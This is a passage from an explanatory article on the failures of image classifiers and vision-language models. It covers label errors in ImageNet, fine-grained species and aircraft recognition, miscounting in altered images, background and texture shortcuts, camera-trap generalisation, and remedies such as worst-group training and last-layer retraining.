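The table gives accuracy on the photographs that show at least one listed object, and treats interchangeable labels such as "laptop" and "notebook" as the same. This makes the scores a little higher than ordinary top-1 accuracy.

| Model | Type | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Classifier trained on ImageNet | 91.3% | 91.4% |
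| EfficientNetV2 | Classifier trained on ImageNet | 87.1% | 88.2% |
| SigLIP2-g | Matches pictures to phrases, like CLIP | 86.7% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Vision-language model | 72.5% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | Vision-language model | 71.0% | 77.0% |

EVA-02 was the best model on a widely used public leaderboard. The vision-language models are much less accurate, but correcting the labels raises their scores much more. EfficientNetV2 beats SigLIP2-g on the original labels and loses to it on the new ones, so the ranking of models can depend on the labels. On the 2,763 photographs whose single correct label differs from the original, GPT-5.4 was right 46 per cent of the time and EVA-02 36 per cent.

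If the new labels are right and about 6,000 of the 50,000 original ones are wrong, a classifier that never made a mistake could match at most 88 per cent of the originals. EVA-02 matches 90.7 per cent of the full set, so it must have repeated at least 1,400 labels that the annotators rejected. Judging by the scores in Volkov and colleagues, it gave the original label for about three in four of the 1,886 photographs that supposedly show nothing on the list, and GPT-5.4 did so for about two in five. EVA-02 has probably learned ImageNet's labelling habits along with its objects. The annotators may also have been too strict with some of these pictures, since GPT-5.4 often agreed with the old label without being trained specifically for this test.

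The new labels aren't final either. Volkov and colleagues are still running a second round of checks, and they warn that their annotators are not wildlife experts and that seeing model predictions may have influenced the annotators' choices. One photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" was identified as a sidewinder only after a reverse image search led to a wildlife biologist in Utah. An earlier relabelling project, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), left out most fine-grained wildlife because it was hard to label. The labels are least reliable for fine-grained distinctions like these, which cause most of the remaining errors.

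Wrong labels are more common among the hardest photographs. ImageNet-Hard is a test of 10,980 pictures that every model in a group got wrong, and *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36 per cent of them have the wrong label.

An improvement of 0.3 points on the validation set is 150 photographs, a small number compared with the roughly 6,000 disputed labels. The net figure also does not show how many answers changed. In the 2022 audit, Greedy Soups corrected 209 of ViT-3B's errors but got 170 pictures wrong that ViT-3B had got right. The panel examined the 198 answers marked wrong that nobody had reviewed before, and found that 92 were correct or came from photographs with faulty labels.

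## Bird species and aircraft types in vision-language models

GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL matched far fewer ImageNet labels than the best classifiers did, even though their training text covers many more animals and machines than ImageNet lists. A vision-language model can answer "Laysan albatross" or "Boeing 707", but getting the name right depends on three components working in sequence, and any of them can lose the detail that separates two species or two aircraft types.

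### How a photograph becomes a name

The vision encoder first divides the picture into square patches and turns each patch into a feature vector. LLaVA and Molmo, two openly published models, use an encoder called CLIP ViT-L/14, which takes pictures of 336 by 336 pixels and divides them into a 24 × 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. If a bird fills half the width of the picture, its bill may cover only one or two patches, and shrinking the photograph to 336 pixels may already have removed the finest markings.

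The details an encoder preserves also depend on its training. CLIP learned from captioned pictures. Training moved each picture's feature vector closer to its own caption's vector and further from those of other captions. If photographs of two albatross species both have the caption "seabird on a beach", this kind of training does little to separate their feature vectors.

Next, a small network called the connector converts the feature vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. In LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small model related to LLaVA, it turns vectors of 1,152 numbers into vectors of 896. The language model then chooses each piece of its answer using softmax scores over its whole vocabulary.

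To name the right species, a model must also have learned to link the bird's appearance to its name. The black-footed albatross is dark brown almost all over, while the Laysan albatross has a white head and belly. Most people can see that difference at once, but they can't name the birds unless they have learned which is which. A model can fail because its features lack the detail or because its language model doesn't connect the detail with the name.

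### Accuracy from class to species

*Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these two causes. Its benchmark, FG-BMK, has 1.01 million questions about 280,000 images from 13 existing collections, which cover birds, dogs, cars, aircraft, food, skin disease and other subjects. The questions are true-or-false, multiple-choice or short-answer. The wrong options come from the same group as the right one wherever possible, so a question about an albatross species offers other albatrosses. The researchers also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that work directly on a model's feature vectors and bypass its language model.

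In multiple-choice questions on 200 bird species, the open model InternVL3 picked the right class (a bird rather than an insect, for example) 99.8 per cent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 90.8 per cent for genus, where it might have to choose between an albatross and a gull, and to 61.2 per cent for species. On true-or-false questions about species it scored 62.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The paper's appendix gives slightly lower figures for genus and species (88.1 and 60.2 per cent), so differences of a point or two mean little. Rewording the questions changed the scores by about a point at most.

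Some of this drop comes from the test itself, because the options become more alike at each level, and most people would also have trouble telling the albatrosses apart. But people consult these models as if they were experts, and a user who asks for a species usually can't check the answer.

Yu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5-flash. Both models become less accurate as the categories narrow, and both struggle with closely related species. Yu and colleagues published the species results for these closed models only as curves, but they give exact scores for Gemini on a different task, which asks about a bird's visible attributes, such as throat colour or tail shape.

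| Attribute | InternVL3 | Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-3.5-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour (average of 16 questions) | 47.4% | 47.2% | 61.2% |
| Pattern | 50.1% | 56.1% | 65.0% |
| Shape | 31.0% | 48.8% | 47.2% |
| Bill length | 71.0% | 71.8% | 86.0% |
| Overall size | 52.6% | 52.7% | 55.9% |

The newer Gemini gained about 14 points on both colour and bill length but lost slightly on shape. Tail shape was especially hard, and the newer Gemini scored 23.5 per cent on it while InternVL3 scored 10.4 per cent. No one could answer some of these questions, since a tail may be folded or hidden. But field guides use these attributes to distinguish species, so a model that gets a third or more of them wrong has a poor basis for choosing between similar birds.

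### General models and specialised ones

The next table compares three ways of naming what is in a photograph. The first column is for a vision-language model's short written answers, the second for a linear probe on a model's features, and the third for the best specialised classifier that Yu and colleagues found for each collection.

| Collection | Short answer | Linear probe | Specialised model |
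|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 85.6% | 91.7% | 93.1% |
| Dogs | 86.5% | 90.5% | 97.3% |
| Cars | 90.6% | 94.3% | 97.1% |
| Food | 95.3% | 95.7% | 98.6% |
| Aircraft | 66.2% | 78.9% | 95.4% |

The short-answer scores overstate how well the vision-language models would do without special training, because the researchers first fine-tuned them on these collections. Even after training on labelled photographs of the same 100 aircraft types, the models answered wrongly a third of the time. The photographs contain enough detail for a model to do much better, since the specialised model scored 95.4 per cent. Specialised models often have components that compare small regions of an object, which standard vision-language models lack.

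### Missing detail or missing names

Yu and colleagues compared multiple-choice answers with linear probes on several image collections to find out where the general models go wrong. Two of the collections show aircraft, one in ordinary photographs and the other, MTARSI, in remote-sensing images of 27 types seen from above.

| Model | Ordinary photos: multiple choice | Ordinary photos: probe | From above: multiple choice | From above: probe |
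|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 58.8% | 62.5% | 60.3% | 94.8% |
| InternVL3 | 85.5% | 45.4% | 64.1% | 88.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 94.8% | 62.1% | 70.1% | 93.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 92.3% | 55.7% | 71.3% | 96.0% |

For the images from above, the probe on Qwen3-VL's features was right 96.0 per cent of the time, but the model itself answered only 71.3 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly. The features clearly separate the types, so the problem must lie in connecting the types with their names. Yu and colleagues think these names are too rare in the training data for the model to have learned the connection. Fine-tuning on specialised images substantially improved the answers, which fits that explanation.

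For the ordinary photographs they draw the opposite conclusion, that the features lack the necessary detail, because a probe on Qwen2.5-VL's features reached only 62.1 per cent. This is less convincing, since the same model got 94.8 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right, which it could hardly do if the detail were missing. Part of the gap probably comes from the tasks, because the probe had to choose among 100 types and the model only among the options in the question. A probe can also miss information that a language model can use. On birds, for example, a probe on LLaVA's encoder features reached 79.8 per cent, while LLaVA, after fine-tuning, named the right species 85.6 per cent of the time. A high probe score is therefore good evidence that the features separate the categories, but a low one doesn't prove that they don't.

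Asking a model to draw is another way to test whether it connects a name with an appearance. Yu and colleagues asked one model, Bagel, to draw aircraft by type name, then used a linear probe to identify the types. The probe identified 53.7 per cent of real photographs but only 13.3 per cent of Bagel's drawings. For birds the figures were 82.4 and 36.6 per cent. Poor drawing could explain some of the gap, but the researchers also found drawings that lacked the defining features of the requested type.

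Knowledge of names is also uneven. LLaVA's accuracy on true-or-false questions ranged from nearly 90 per cent for some bird species to about 30 for others. Each photograph came with one correct and one incorrect name, so guessing would score about 50. A score of 30 means that LLaVA tended to accept the wrong name and reject the right one. Fine-tuning on equal numbers of questions for every species raised accuracy to a high level on all of them, so the weak species were not inherently harder to learn. Because the species names were almost absent from LLaVA's image training data, Yu and colleagues attribute the unevenness largely to its language model, which had learned about some birds from text but not others. GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5-flash also do much better on some categories than on others.

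### Detail lost in the connector

Yu and colleagues ran the same kind of probe on LLaVA's features before and after the connector. Accuracy fell from 79.8 to 73.2 per cent on birds, from 87.6 to 83.9 on cars and from 94.3 to 93.4 on food. The average loss across five datasets was 3.4 percentage points.

One likely cause is the text used to train the connector. One photograph, for example, has the caption "a small brown bird drinking water from a puddle". A connector can get a low loss on this picture by passing on "small", "brown", "bird" and "puddle", even if it drops the markings on the wings. Retraining the connector with captions that named the species or type raised the probe's accuracy on birds to 75.1 per cent. This recovered less than a third of the accuracy lost on birds, but most of the accuracy lost on dogs. After the usual fine-tuning, LLaVA's short answers improved by about a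 point on birds, cars and dogs. The connector does lose detail, but retraining it this way doesn't close a gap like the one of nearly 30 points on aircraft.

The encoder's training method seems to matter more than its size. DINOv2-B, trained only on images, beat the larger BEiT3-L by 8 points on birds. BEiT3 learned mainly by filling in hidden parts of images and text, which doesn't directly reward separating similar categories.

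### Which component matters most

A probe shows what information is present at one stage, but not how much a better component would help. Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026), in *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, measured this by replacing components one at a time. They turned four image collections (ImageNet, flowers, pets and food) into multiple-choice questions with five options. A separate model chose the four most plausible wrong options for each picture, which kept the questions difficult. CLIP scored 75.2 per cent when choosing among all 102 types of flower and only 78.3 per cent with five options.

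The first experiment compared existing vision-language models with their own CLIP-type encoders, which can label a picture without a language model. Molmo averaged 68.4 per cent on fine-grained classification, while the CLIP encoder inside it reached 86.7. The best of the 15 models, Qwen2-VL, was 4.6 points behind its encoder. Standard tests of general ability didn't reveal differences in fine-grained performance. CogVLM-Chat and a version of LLaVA both averaged about 48 per cent on general questions about pictures, but scored 77.3 and 58.1 per cent on the fine-grained ones.

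Ghosh and colleagues then trained their own models in 22 experiments. The table follows one sequence that starts from LLaVA's design and changes one thing at each step up to the 73.4 per cent result. The last two rows are for Qwen2-VL, which had far more training data. The general score averages three tests of knowledge and reasoning about pictures.

| Model | Fine-grained | General |
|---|---|---|
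| LLaVA design, no training on captions | 52.8% | 39.3% |
| Connector trained on captions | 57.9% | 41.2% |
| Better language model (Qwen2 for Vicuna) | 63.0% | 48.3% |
| Better encoder (DFN-CLIP for CLIP) | 68.0% | 49.5% |
| Language model also trained on captions | 73.4% | 49.9% |
| Qwen2-VL, with LLaVA's final fine-tuning | 85.5% | 61.1% |
| Qwen2-VL as released | 87.9% | 62.4% |

Each of the four changes added about 5 points to the fine-grained score, but their effects on the general score differed. The better language model added 7.1 points to the general score, while the better encoder added only 1.2. This helps explain how a developer who looks only at general tests could neglect the encoder. The gains depend on the order of the changes. With the older language model and no training on captions, the better encoder raised the fine-grained score by just 0.1 points, apparently because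 the rest of the model couldn't use it.

The largest step in the table is the 12 points between the best of these experiments and Qwen2-VL with the same final fine-tuning. Ghosh and colleagues attribute it mainly to the amount of training data. Qwen2-VL's developers used 1.4 trillion tokens (pieces of text or pictures), about 7,000 times as many as the roughly 200 million in LLaVA's captions. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the researchers couldn't train at that scale and Qwen2-VL's architecture also differs. Surprisingly, detailed human descriptions averaging 169 words did no better than web captions averaging 10 words, such as "front panel bracket cover for suzuki". The models in the study date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact scores are out of date, though most current open models still combine an encoder, a connector and a language model.

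### When expectation overrides the image

Even when the detail survives, the language model may give an answer that fits its expectations better than the picture. Yu and colleagues tested this by adding a false hint to their questions, such as a remark that the bird seems to be a black-footed albatross. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on true-or-false questions about birds fell from 71.5 to 28.7 per cent, well below chance. The strongest blur they applied to the same pictures lowered it only to 65.6 per cent.

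Accuracy fell less on multiple-choice questions, with Qwen2.5-VL dropping from 74.0 to 63.0 per cent, though LLaVA-1.5, an older model, dropped from 44.6 to 3.6. The effect also extends beyond fine distinctions. On a collection of everyday objects, Qwen2.5-VL's true-or-false accuracy fell from 97.8 to 50.8 per cent. In ordinary conversation a remark from the user is evidence, and a person unsure about an albatross might reasonably defer to it, but deferring about an everyday object in plain view is harder to excuse.

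Expectations can also come from training, without any hint. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) asked five leading models of the time to count features in altered pictures of familiar things, such as an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe or a bird with a third leg. Every model answered every question about the original pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, accuracy averaged 17.05 per cent, and 75.7 per cent of the answers were what common knowledge would suggest. Accuracy was 2.1 per cent for animals with an extra leg.

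The average of 17 per cent includes yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, on which the models scored about 51 per cent, roughly what guessing would give. Without those questions, the average is about 11 per cent. The perfect score on the original images is weak evidence that the models can count, because a model can answer "four" for a dog's legs without counting them.

Training might produce this behaviour because pictures of five-legged dogs are so rare. Suppose that one dog picture in 10,000 shows five legs, and that the evidence in a particular picture favours five legs over four by 100 to 1. The odds of five legs are then about 100 times 1 in 10,000, or 1 in 100, so "four" is still by far the better answer. These numbers are invented, and a clear photograph of five legs should count for much more than 100 to 1. The models give such a photograph too little weight, but this rarely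 causes errors in training.

The background of a picture strengthens the expectation. When Vo and colleagues removed the background from the altered pictures, average accuracy rose from 17 to 38 per cent. Writing the subject's name on the picture lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, and asking the models to double-check their answers raised it by only 2.7 points. By the same reasoning, a finger in a bun should be harder for a vision-language model to identify than a finger on a table, though none of these studies tested this.

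Vo and colleagues trained probes to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals at successive stages of LLaVA-OneVision-S, to find where the model loses information about the extra leg.

| Stage | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on the encoder's output | 95.3% |
| Probe after the connector | 91.2% |
| Probe on the last layer of the language model | 89.1% |
| The model's own answer | 49.7% |

The information declines slightly through the layers but is still present in the last one, just before the model answers. Yet the model answered "four" for 99.4 per cent of the five-legged animals. This is the study's strongest evidence that the language model does not use the information the encoder supplies, but it has weaknesses. LLaVA-OneVision-S has a tiny language model that got only 65.5 per cent right when asked to tell four plain rectangles from five. The probes also trained on about 5,600 pictures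 for this one question. And because an image generator had added the extra legs, the probes may have detected traces of the editing as well as the legs.

### Hands with six fingers, and newer models

Results on hands are still mostly single examples. *CDH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of pictures that contradict common sense, includes a picture of a person with five fingers on one hand and six on the other. The paper prints a model's reply, which states several times that both hands have five. The question's convoluted wording may have caused part of the error.

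*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces which internal features led a model to answer "five" for a six-fingered hand. One feature representing a hand together with the number five seemed to drive the answer. The researchers had earlier found features that respond to groups of three objects, but they found none here for six. The model appeared to recognise a hand and recall the usual number of fingers without counting. The researchers couldn't tell whether the encoder had represented the sixth finger too weakly or the language model had failed to use it, so Vo and colleagues' finding about legs may not carry over to fingers.

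Newer models still make this kind of mistake. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of pictures that differ only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four, and tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5. Average accuracy was 91.6 per cent on the normal pictures and 49.5 per cent on the altered ones. In 77 per cent of the errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual number. Sonnet 5 scored highest on the normal pictures, at 96.9 per cent, but only 47.5 per cent on the altered ones, where the best open model, Gemma-4-31B, scored 64.6 per cent.

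Models' higher score on *CounterCount*, 50 per cent against 17 per cent in Vo and colleagues' test, doesn't show that they have improved. *CounterCount* offers four options, so guessing gives 25 per cent, and some of its alterations are more obvious, such as a giraffe with five heads. The human score of 97.5 per cent on altered pictures slightly overstates how well individuals do, because it uses the majority answer of 25 people for each picture, but the gap between people and models is too large for the voting to explain.

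The models gave the usual number more often when a part was missing (64 to 67 per cent of the time) than when there was an extra one (22 to 36 per cent). If this applies to hands, models would overlook a missing finger more often than a sixth one.

Alzahrani and colleagues tried several remedies. Warning the models that some pictures had been altered raised accuracy on those pictures by 4.3 points, and so did blurring everything except the parts to be counted. Letting four of the open models reason at length before answering added 3.8 points. The researchers ran both closed models with reasoning off, so people who turn it on may see somewhat better results.

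## Camera-trap animals and recognition by background

Vision-language models counted legs more accurately once researchers had removed the background, and backgrounds can mislead a plain classifier too. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) opens with three photographs of cows and the labels they received from Clarifai, a commercial recognition service. For cows on an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a score of 0.99. For a beach scene, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For the third photograph, in another unusual setting, it returned "mammal" but not "cow".

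Three pictures are weak evidence, and "cow" may have been sixth on the list. Beery and colleagues used camera-trap images to measure the effect properly.

### The same animals at a different camera

Biologists leave camera traps in the wild, where heat or motion triggers them. Each camera's background hardly changes, and no photographer picks the moment or the angle. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 pictures from 20 cameras in the American Southwest, with 15 labels such as "coyote" and "bird". They set aside nine cameras for testing and one for adjustments. At the other ten, they trained on pictures from even days and tested on pictures from odd days, so both sets covered the same seasons. The mix of species was similar in the tests at the nine new cameras and the ten training cameras, so the main differences were the scene, the lighting and the camera.

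They used Inception-v3, a network already trained on ImageNet, and left out empty pictures. The table shows how often it gave the wrong label.

| What the classifier received | Familiar cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Only the box around the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Only the box, with a burst counted as right if any frame was | 5.5% | 12.1% |

Cropping the images to the animal removed most of the background and cut the gap in error rate between familiar and new cameras from 22 percentage points to 11. But the error rate at new cameras was still 2.4 times the rate at familiar ones, so background can't be the whole cause. Some cameras used infrared light at night and others a white flash, and the distance and angle to the animals varied. Some errors had more to do with pose, as when the network labelled a bobcat "raccoon" with a score of 0.84.

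More pictures from the same places barely helped. In separate runs on cropped animals, quadrupling the training images per location raised accuracy at new cameras only from 80.6 to 83.4 per cent. Beery and colleagues estimated that the network needed about 10,000 examples of a species to do as well at new cameras as it did at familiar ones with 500 examples, but this estimate is rough because the lines it is based on fit the data loosely.

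Finding animals worked better at new cameras than naming them did. A detector's mean average precision, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds, fell from about 77 per cent at familiar cameras to about 71 per cent at new ones. With whole bursts of frames, it was about 85 per cent at both.

### Camera traps since 2018

The iWildCam competitions made testing on unseen cameras standard. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten tests of distribution shift, includes an iWildCam set of 203,029 photographs from 323 cameras. It scores models by macro F1, which averages the F1 of every species so that rare animals count as much as common ones. Models given ordinary training scored 47 per cent on familiar cameras and 31 per cent on new ones, and existing methods for handling such shifts didn't close the gap. Koh and colleagues chose the ten datasets because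 accuracy fell on them, and left out others where it hardly fell, including one of driving scenes from different places. WILDS therefore can't show how often a change of location lowers accuracy.

Recent models are trained on far more animals. BioCLIP 2, a relative of CLIP trained on biological images and text, can name over 800,000 species. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, tested it without further training on images from 546 cameras. They gave it images cropped to the animals and a list of the species expected at each site. It was over 90 per cent accurate at 161 cameras and between 50 and 80 per cent accurate at 162.

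Training on pictures from the same camera can lower accuracy rather than fix the weak sites. Jeon and colleagues repeatedly retrained the model on all the labelled pictures a camera had taken so far, then tested it on pictures from the following period. On 20 cameras, average accuracy fell from 75.8 to 53.2 per cent. The training pictures were few and mostly showed common animals, because some species had hardly walked past yet. Backgrounds and species also changed from one period to the next. Adjusting fewer weights and making the loss count rare species more raised the average to 82.2 per cent.

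Regional models do well in their own regions, though part of their advantage comes from their label lists. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) reports that a model tuned for British wildlife gave the exact species, or correctly reported no animal, for 88.8 per cent of 20,212 unfamiliar images. Google's SpeciesNet scored 59.0 per cent, and DeepFaune, which the British model was built from, scored 56.5. When compared on equivalent labels, the British model and DeepFaune had almost the same macro F1, at 0.850 and 0.855. This suggests that DeepFaune scored lower mainly because of the labels available to it, although the macro F1 figures are uncertain because two species had only three images each.

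*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) recommends using one general model to find the animal and a regional one to name it. This fits the 2018 result that detection transfers better than identification.

### Why training rewards the grass

Suppose a training set has 1,000 cows, 950 on grass and 50 on sand, and 1,000 camels, 950 on sand and 50 on grass. One possible rule uses only the background, labelling grass "cow" and sand "camel". Another uses only the animal and is right 90 per cent of the time on any background, with errors when the animal is far away or badly lit.

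| | Grass rule | Animal rule |
|---|---|---|
| 950 cows on grass | 100% | 90% |
| 50 cows on sand | 0% | 90% |
| All 1,000 cows | 95% | 90% |
| Cows in a region where 80% stand on sand | 20% | 90% |

The camels give the same averages, so the grass rule scores higher on the training set and on any test set drawn from the same collection. It would score much lower in the sandy region.

A network can also combine the two clues, but here that doesn't change the answer. Sand favours "camel" by 950 to 50, or 19 to 1, while the look of the animal favours "cow" by 9 to 1. If the two clues go wrong independently, the odds that a cow-like animal on sand is a cow are 9 to 19, a probability of about 32 per cent. The classifier with the highest accuracy on this collection therefore answers "camel" even when it has recognised the cow's shape. The training loss doesn't distinguish the animal from the background,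 and it favours using each only to the extent that it helps predict the label.

The 2020 paper on shortcut learning by Geirhos and colleagues defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. One network learned to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals partly by identifying the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and using how common pneumonia was there. It did much worse on scans from other hospitals. Animals use shortcuts too. The paper includes an anecdote about rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint.

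Adding pictures of cows on sand removes the shortcut by reducing the 19-to-1 ratio, but adding more pictures like the existing ones doesn't, because the cue stays as useful as before.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

A shortcut can also lie in the object itself. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether convolutional networks such as AlexNet recognise things by shape or by texture. They made 1,280 images in which the two conflicted, using style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture with the texture of another. The best-known example is a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a score of 63.9 per cent, and none of its top three labels was a kind of cat.

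People saw each image for 0.3 seconds, followed by a patch of noise, and then clicked one of 16 icons. The measure of shape bias is

shape bias = S / (S + T)

where S is the number of answers that match the shape and T the number that match the texture. People scored 95.9 per cent, ResNet-50 22.1 per cent and AlexNet 42.9 per cent. The measure leaves out answers that match neither, and there were many of these because some images were hard for everyone.

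The networks were capable of using shape. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet's pictures in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained a new ResNet-50 on them. Its shape bias was 81 per cent. But texture is a useful clue in ordinary photographs, and the new network got only 60.2 per cent of ordinary ImageNet pictures right, compared with 76.1 per cent for the standard network.

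Later work disputes how much of the result is due to texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) argues that the "texture" in these images also carried colour and pieces of outline, and that the icons may have steered people towards shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows more images in which the texture contains parts of outlines. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing the background texture around the object raised standard networks' shape scores as much as training on repainted pictures did. The original finding that networks and people classify these images differently still holds, but the 22 per cent partly reflects how the images were made.

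Some larger models score much closer to people. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, reported a shape bias of 87 per cent for their largest image model. A model can follow outlines in this test and still be misled by an object's surroundings. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 kinds of spurious cue from real mistakes by GPT-4o and used them to write multiple-choice questions. The best of 15 vision-language models got 37.1 per cent right. The low scores are partly a result of basing the questions on one model's errors, so they are a poor guide to performance in everyday use. Fine-tuning on artificial examples of such cues raised accuracy to 78.4 per cent.

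### Confident answers from a twentieth of the picture

People can see the cues in the shortcuts described so far. But in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found networks that confidently classified image fragments in which people could see almost nothing. Their method starts with the whole image and repeatedly masks the pixels whose loss least reduces the network's confidence, until only a small set remains.

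On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 was right 95.2 per cent of the time on full images and 94.8 per cent when it saw only the 5 per cent of pixels chosen this way. Four people who tried to classify 100 of these fragments averaged 19.2 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. On ImageNet, a network needed on average about 9 per cent of an image to reach 90 per cent confidence. For a pizza, the pixels that were kept mostly showed the edge of the plate and the table. For a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they showed sky.

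Networks often misclassified fragments chosen for another network. A second ResNet-18, identical except for its random starting weights, was right on only 25.8 per cent of the first one's fragments. When Carter and colleagues trained new networks only on fragments, these did about as well on test fragments as ordinary networks did on full pictures. The researchers concluded that the fragments contain real patterns of the collection. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the network that chose the pixels had seen the whole test picture, and its choice may reveal its answer. Random pixels avoid that problem, and networks trained on a random 5 per cent of each picture still reached about 50 per cent accuracy, five times the rate of guessing.

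In *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models*, an article from MIT's computing department, EECS, Carter mainly blames the datasets. The article suggests photographing objects against uninformative backgrounds. An easier partial remedy is to delete a random fifth of each image's pixels during both training and use. This lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures by about one percentage point, but raised it on blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged ones from 75.1 to 80.4 per cent.

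### Training for the worst group

If developers know which cue is misleading, they can change the training objective. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a test called Waterbirds, in which a model must tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The background matches the type of bird in about 95 per cent of the 4,795 training pictures, and only 56 show a waterbird on land.

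Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all pictures, and those 56 make up about 1 per cent of it. Sagawa and colleagues divided the pictures into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background, and minimised the largest of the four group losses:

minimise max(L₁, L₂, L₃, L₄)

where each L is the average loss within one group. In the cow example, this goal selects the animal rule, whose worst group scores 90 per cent, over the grass rule, whose worst group scores 0.

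| Training on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Worst-group, usual settings | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Worst-group, strong penalty on large weights | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Worst-group, stopped early | 93.2% | 86.0% |

With the usual settings the method helped somewhat here, but on a test of hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy on the worst group stayed at 41.1 per cent. A large network can memorise its training pictures, including the 56 exceptions. Every group's loss is then close to zero, so giving the worst group more weight has little effect. A strong penalty on large network weights, or stopping training early, prevents the memorising and keeps the group losses different enough for the method to work. Adding the penalty to ordinary training makes things worse, with accuracy on the worst group at 21.3 per cent.

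The method's main limit is that someone has to know the cue beforehand and record it for every training picture. Some cues are hard to anticipate, such as the patches of sky in pictures of traffic lights.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network in the ordinary way, then replaced only its last layer, training the new one on a small set with equal numbers of images from each group. In such a set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so the background no longer helps to predict the label.

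On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent. The starting figure is higher than Sagawa's because the training settings differed. Average accuracy fell from 98.1 to 94.2 per cent, as you would expect when a network stops using a clue that is right 95 per cent of the time.

The new layer received only the old feature vector, so the network must already have learned to recognise the birds. Kirichenko and colleagues supported this with a further experiment, in which they trained a network on pictures whose background always matched the bird. It scored 38.4 per cent on its worst group in the mixed test, but about 94 per cent when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The raw scores for a picture were roughly the sum of the scores for the bird alone and for the background alone. The background had outweighed the bird in the last layer, much as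 sand outweighed the cow's shape at 19 to 9.

These networks had already been trained on ImageNet, which may have taught them about birds, so the researchers also trained small networks from scratch on artificial pictures with an easy clue in the top half and a harder one in the bottom half. When the easy clue matched the label 99 per cent of the time, a new last layer could recover the harder clue almost fully, but not when the match was perfect and the harder clue was a car or a truck. A few exceptions in the training set may therefore be enough for a network to learn the object, even if its answers don't yet reflect this.

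Retraining only the last layer helped less with texture. It raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 21.4 to 34.0 per cent, while training the whole network on repainted pictures achieved 81.4 per cent. But ordinary fine-tuning, which retrains every layer, often lowers accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) broke CLIP's feature vectors down into simpler features and found that only 19 per cent of these remained after ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet. Their method penalises features that weren't active before, so that training mostly changes the strength of existing ones. It matched or beat the best earlier methods on several tests of distribution shift.

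Last-layer retraining still needs a balanced set of labelled pictures, though it can be much smaller than the training set. Later researchers avoided labelling the groups by giving extra weight to held-out pictures that the network gets wrong. Even a small balanced set is hard to get for a new camera trap, because rare species may not appear for months.

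## Everyday objects in unusual poses and places

Most people photograph a chair when it is upright and near the middle of the frame. Classifiers trained on these photographs get little practice with a chair lying on a bed or seen from directly above. Since 2018 researchers have built several tests from pictures of objects in such unusual positions. The best scores on one test have risen from about 2 per cent to about 90 per cent, though the significance of that rise depends on how the researchers chose the pictures.

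### Photographs chosen because a network failed

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019), which also introduced ImageNet-O, presents ImageNet-A, a test built from real, unaltered photographs. The test uses 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, including "hotdog". It avoids labels that are close to each other, such as similar breeds of terrier, so that any mistake is a serious one, like taking a Persian cat for a candle.

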